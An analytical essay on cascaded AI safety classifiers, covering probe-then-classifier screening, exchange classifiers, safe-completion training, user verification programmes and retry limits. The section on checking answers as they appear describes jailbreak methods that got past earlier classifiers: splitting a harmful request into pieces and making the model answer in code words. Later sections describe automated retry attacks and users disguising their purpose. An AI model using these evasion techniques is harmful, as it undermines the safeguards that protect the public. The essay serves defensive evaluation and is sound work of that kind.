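Positive scores indicate harm. If the probe gives 2 and the second classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25, and a system that blocks scores above zero lets the exchange through. If the probe gives 4, the final score is 0.85 and the system blocks the exchange, even though the second classifier still gives −3. The second stage can therefore clear the probe's doubtful flags but not its very confident ones.

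Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which normally means the system records its decisions without enforcing them. Out of every million queries, the probe sent about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system ultimately flagged about 500. The second stage cleared 99% of the queries it received, so a system that refused everything the probe sent on would have been unusable.

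Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the resulting 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. Under either definition, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05% when nearly all traffic is harmless. But under the paper's definition, anywhere from none to all of the 500 flags could have been correct.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first version of its classifiers. The baseline is from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which reported a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The newer paper reports a rate of 0.073% for its own version of the older design on production traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. The table compares the four systems in the newer paper. A serious jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more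 than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Queries flagged | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

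The saving in compute is the clearest result, and simple arithmetic explains much of it. In the third system, the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the larger one and processes all traffic, while the larger one processes about 10%. Together they use 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. Replacing the small classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic lowers this to 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the researchers' measurement. The drop from 150 to 27.8 is due more to a newer, more efficient classifier than to the two-stage design.

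The evidence on security is weaker because the counts are small. At the third system's rate of success, 198,000 attempts would produce one serious jailbreak or none about half the time, so the last system may be no harder to break than the third. The attackers also learned as they went, and the test questions and rewards changed between systems. The third system withstood the main test, but expert attackers outside that test later used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks.

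The two stages seem to detect different things. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, so a second check is especially useful for those requests.

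A later stage that reviews only flagged requests can't catch what the first stage missed. The probe partly avoids this limit because it screens continuously, so it can pass a request and still flag the exchange 200 words into the answer.

A two-stage check can still produce many false positives if the company leaves a wide safety margin. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic said it expected Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It attributed this to less restrictive rules, which let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1, released later with a wider margin, still triggers its classifiers more often than Opus 5 does, according to its system card.

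### Checking the answer as it appears

A request can look harmless even when the answer to it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues found two ways attackers got past a system that checked requests and answers separately. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, or get the model to answer in code words. An answer in code words looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the request that set up the code.

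The researchers replaced the classifier for requests with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then rereads it together with the answer as the answer grows. The rate of serious jailbreaks fell by about half, though this estimate is based on only two successes against the new system. One attack worked for all eight questions and took 100 hours to find, whereas four such attacks had worked on the older system, after an average of 27 hours each. The exchange classifier used 50% more computing power, so the researchers then developed the two-stage versions.

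Checking the answer mainly corrects false negatives. It could also clear harmless requests that sound dangerous, if the system let the model write an answer and judged only that answer. But the exchange classifier also judges the request by itself at the start, and if it flags the request then, there is no answer to check.

A check that runs throughout an answer can go wrong at many points. If it had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly firing on each short stretch of text, an answer with 100 stretches would have about a 1% chance of a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this risk by training the probe on the average score over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is −1.4 and the probe does not fire. In live use, the probe keeps a running average instead.

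Some harmful and harmless exchanges begin identically. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate of harm toward 50% on the shared beginning, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. The researchers' method gives little weight to the parts of an exchange where the estimate is low and a great deal to the parts where it is high, so training heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. With both changes, the probe missed about 1.4% of the earlier attacks when set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It performed worse when either change was left out.

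When a developer streams answers as the model writes them, stopping midway leaves a partial answer on the screen. Anthropic's automatic fallback gives this text to the second model, which continues from there. Without streaming, the second model starts again without the first attempt. The developer pays for the interrupted text in both cases. Stopping late also can't undo actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

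OpenAI has used a different arrangement. For certain GPT-5.6 models, it describes an additional check that pauses some cybersecurity and biology requests. If the answer passes, it continues. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. When the first check wrongly flags a request and the second check corrects the error, the user gets a delayed answer instead of a weaker one. Users who don't want to wait can retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI hasn't published how long the delay lasts or what share of paused answers pass.

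### Escalating after a cheap attempt

Cascades apply the same idea to difficulty, using a cheap model's answer to decide whether to call a stronger one. AutoMix, an early example by Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, combines models' outputs using confidence scores and a learned router, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

To see what the cheap model's answer is worth as information, take the imaginary company from the section on probability theory, with 7,000 easy and 3,000 hard requests. The weak model alone gets 7,780 of the 10,000 right. Now add a check that rejects 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones:

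- The check accepts 7,002 right answers and 666 wrong ones.
- It sends 2,332 requests to the strong model, compared with 3,000 under a perfect difficulty router.

Accuracy depends on whether the two models fail on the same requests. If the strong model's chance of success doesn't depend on whether the weak model failed, the company gets 90.1% of its answers right, slightly more than the 89.8% from a router that labels every request's difficulty correctly. The check does better because it also finds easy requests that the weak model got wrong. But if the strong model fails only where the weak one failed too, accuracy is 86.7%, below the 88.7% from a router that mislabels one request in ten.

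Similar models tend to fail together, so the lower figure may be closer to what many companies would see. This could be one reason FrugalGPT did worse in later tests than its designers reported.

A cascade can correct a wrong answer only if the check rejects it. The 666 wrong answers that passed the check go straight to the user, and when the check rejects a right answer, the strong model may replace it with a wrong one.

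### Letting the answering model decide how much to say

All the designs so far end in a choice between two outcomes, such as blocking or answering. For many dual-use requests, the best response is somewhere in between. A student who asks how car thieves work may need an overview of common methods but not instructions.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give partial answers. Earlier models had learned to label the user's intent and then either comply or refuse, so the answer depended entirely on the label. OpenAI's o3 gave full instructions in response to a neutrally worded question about setting off fireworks, but refused when the researchers asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, which changed the label.

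The new training gives each answer two scores between 0 and 1, for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), and rewards the model with their product:

reward = h × s.

A detailed but dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.1 scores 0.09, and a flat refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 scores 0.10. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, which scores 0.60, so training favours it over both. Helpfulness (h) includes suggesting a safer alternative or explaining a refusal.

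Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in the type of safety training. They tested both versions on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT use, with four answers to each. The version trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and for malicious prompts the difference was more than one point on a four-point scale.

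That last gain is less alarming than it sounds. A model can gain a full point just by refusing more constructively, because the scale gives 1 to a flat refusal and 2 to a reply that explains the risks without helping with the task. The researchers also rated helpfulness only for answers they had judged safe, so the two versions' averages cover somewhat different sets of answers.

The researchers also had people compare the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so they were not simply checking whether the model followed its training.

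| Judgment by human reviewers | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which the answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% |

This is good evidence that partial answers can help users without making the model less safe. GPT-5 improved on o3 by larger margins, including 9 percentage points in safety on dual-use prompts, but those two models differ in many other ways.

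On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two smaller versions were equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the new version gave unsafe answers slightly more often to malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think these answers were probably less serious.

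A safe completion doesn't need another model at run time, and it reduces the effects of both kinds of error. A harmless user who sounds suspicious still gets something useful, and a malicious one who sounds innocent gets less detail. But the model that judges the answer is also the one an attacker is trying to manipulate, so companies still add separate classifiers. The graders assessed each answer by itself, so they didn't test whether someone could combine several acceptable answers into something dangerous.

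### Handing a request back or asking a question

An agent that receives the wrong kind of request could return it instead of trying to handle it. The refund agent in the bank example has two possible clues that the request was misclassified. The customer denies ever staying at the hotel, and none of the agent's tools can deal with fraud. The agent sees the denial only if it receives the original message along with the form.

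In the invented figures for that bank, the classifier mislabeled 100 of 1,000 requests, and the bank resolved 15 of those, compared with 75 if they had been labeled correctly. If the agents noticed 60 of the 100 mistakes and returned those requests, and each then got the right label, the bank would resolve about 36 more requests. Agents would also return some requests that were in the right place. Two agents might keep sending the same request to each other, so the bank would need a limit on transfers, after which a person takes over.

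Asking the customer provides information that the original message lacks. For example, "Did you book this hotel yourself?" would separate a refund from a fraud case. Chow's rule can be used to decide when to ask. If a wrong label delays the customer by 30 minutes and a question takes one minute, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a wrong label is above 1 in 30. It should ask if the classifier is 70% sure, but not if it is 98% sure.

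Cemri and colleagues found that 6.8% of failures in agent teams were failures to ask for clarification, which suggests that agents ask too rarely. The figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have succeeded if the agent had asked, and an agent that asks about everything is of little use.

For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to compare each proposed action with what the customer has authorised. The software should refuse unauthorised actions and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves them. If nobody is available to review an action, it should not go ahead. This can prevent damage from a misjudged request, but it leaves the agent idle until someone responds.

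Asking a question works well in the hotel example because the customer wants the bank to know the truth, but "Do you have permission to test this network?" works badly, since an attacker would also say yes.

### Users who reverse a label

A user who switches back to the stronger model may trigger the same flag again, because the original request is still in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, editing the earlier message before retrying often helps. The classifier can use the user's knowledge of what they meant only if the user puts it into the text.

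Users can also turn automatic switching off. A flag then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it unchanged to a less capable model. This takes a moment's attention but prevents a weaker model from answering question after question unnoticed. With this setting, the person with 50 documents, one of which analysed a computer virus, could have removed that document and continued with Fable 5.2. Someone who leaves an agent working overnight might prefer the automatic switch, since a pause could mean returning to unfinished work.

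Reporting an error is slower. Claude users can send feedback about a wrong block, which helps Anthropic improve the classifiers but doesn't unblock the request. In an email to a customer about its programme for security professionals, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for disputing individual blocks, which staff review. At OpenAI, a thumbs-down on an answer doesn't lift the additional checks on an account. Users whose clearly harmless requests are repeatedly blocked can contact support with the time, the exact message and the request's identifier.

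Neither company has published how many reports it receives, how many it upholds or how long a review takes. The number of upheld reports would be useful, but only as a minimum count of false positives, because many users will reword the request or give up rather than file a report.

### Proving who is asking

Reading a request more accurately doesn't always show whether it is legitimate or harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the program's developer or from someone planning to break into it. Anthropic likewise says that whether high-risk security work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation.

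Both companies therefore let some users prove their identity and purpose. OpenAI's approval applies to a particular person or service, workspace, model and product. Its most specialised cybersecurity models require a separate approval. Anthropic asks applicants for details of their organisation, a description of their security work and a statement about their own security controls, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense access tier.

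The process can be fast. An earlier version of Anthropic's page gave a target of two business days for a decision. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic approved about three hours after Claude blocked their request. The newsletter suggests that Anthropic seems to look for published work connected to a specific organisation. If so, a student or newcomer with the same legitimate purpose might not be approved.

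Biology programmes are more restrictive. OpenAI checks an applicant's identity and affiliation, and whether the proposed research fits the institution's mission. OpenAI says that approved institutions can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but that its systems still block anything associated with weapons. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations doing legitimate research. In an announcement about support for scientists, Anthropic said that its Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug development questions, and that it was working with the US government on access to its Mythos models.

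*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends a similar arrangement for biology tools in general. Developers would assess the risk of each tool and check users of the riskier ones more thoroughly. NTI accepts that developers still have to work out the details.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who ask for help breaking into a test network are attackers, and that a verification programme approves 80% of the legitimate applicants and 2% of the attackers. It approves 784 legitimate users and, on average, 0.4 attackers, so attackers make up 1 in 50 applicants but only about 1 in 2,000 approved users. Few text classifiers could separate the groups so well when both send the same requests. But 196 legitimate users remain blocked, and an attacker who is approved can do more damage than one who gets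 a single request past a classifier.

Those approval rates are invented because the companies haven't published real ones. They also haven't reported how often approved users turned out to be malicious.

### The case against easy reversal

People can abuse any way of reversing a label, for example by stealing an approved account, inventing an affiliation or writing a convincing appeal. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, describes users who got around geographic restrictions and hid the purpose of their work. Anthropic didn't know whether they intended to make a weapon, but the case shows that some users will disguise their purpose. A programme that relies on a stated purpose therefore has to check it.

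Retries create another problem because an attacker can reword a flagged message just as an honest user can. If each new wording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 63% after 100 attempts and 98% after 400. An attacker who can see which attempts came closer would need fewer attempts.

Anthropic tested this situation on Opus 5. An attacking model could call Opus 5 up to 400 times for each task, was shown when a classifier blocked a request, and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The system card reports a very low success rate, similar to Fable 5's. Gray Swan, an outside company, made 150 automated attempts at each of a set of example tasks, and none succeeded. Trajectory Labs, also an outside company, spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts written for that task, which Anthropic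 doesn't expect to work readily on others. These results suggest that repeated attempts against Opus 5 succeed far less often than the 1% calculation implies, probably because the classifier blocks similar wordings for the same reason.

Companies can limit retries without forbidding them, for example by counting them. On Anthropic's interface, a refused request still uses up part of a developer's allowance. If an account sends many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run its additional checks on everything the account sends, and further risky requests can extend that period. This slows down an attacker, but an honest researcher who rewords a blocked question five times could get the same treatment.

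Sticky routing also limits probing, because later requests in a flagged conversation usually don't reach the stronger model. However, Anthropic's system recognises a conversation by its earlier text, so an attacker can probably get around this limit by changing that text or starting a new conversation.

Records help a company find attackers whom the classifier missed. Anthropic generally requires users in its Cyber Verification Program to let it keep their data in return for fewer restrictions, according to its page about the programme. Records can also help honest developers find out which safeguard keeps interrupting legitimate work. Anthropic's documentation says that a switched answer includes the category of the flag, which the UK AI Security Institute's guide had described as missing.

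Anthropic's charges for some blocked requests do little to stop a small attack. At Opus 5's price of $5 per million input tokens, 400 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2. A million would cost $5,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded group. Anthropic also doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before an answer begins, so people can use them to test the cybersecurity classifier's limits for free.
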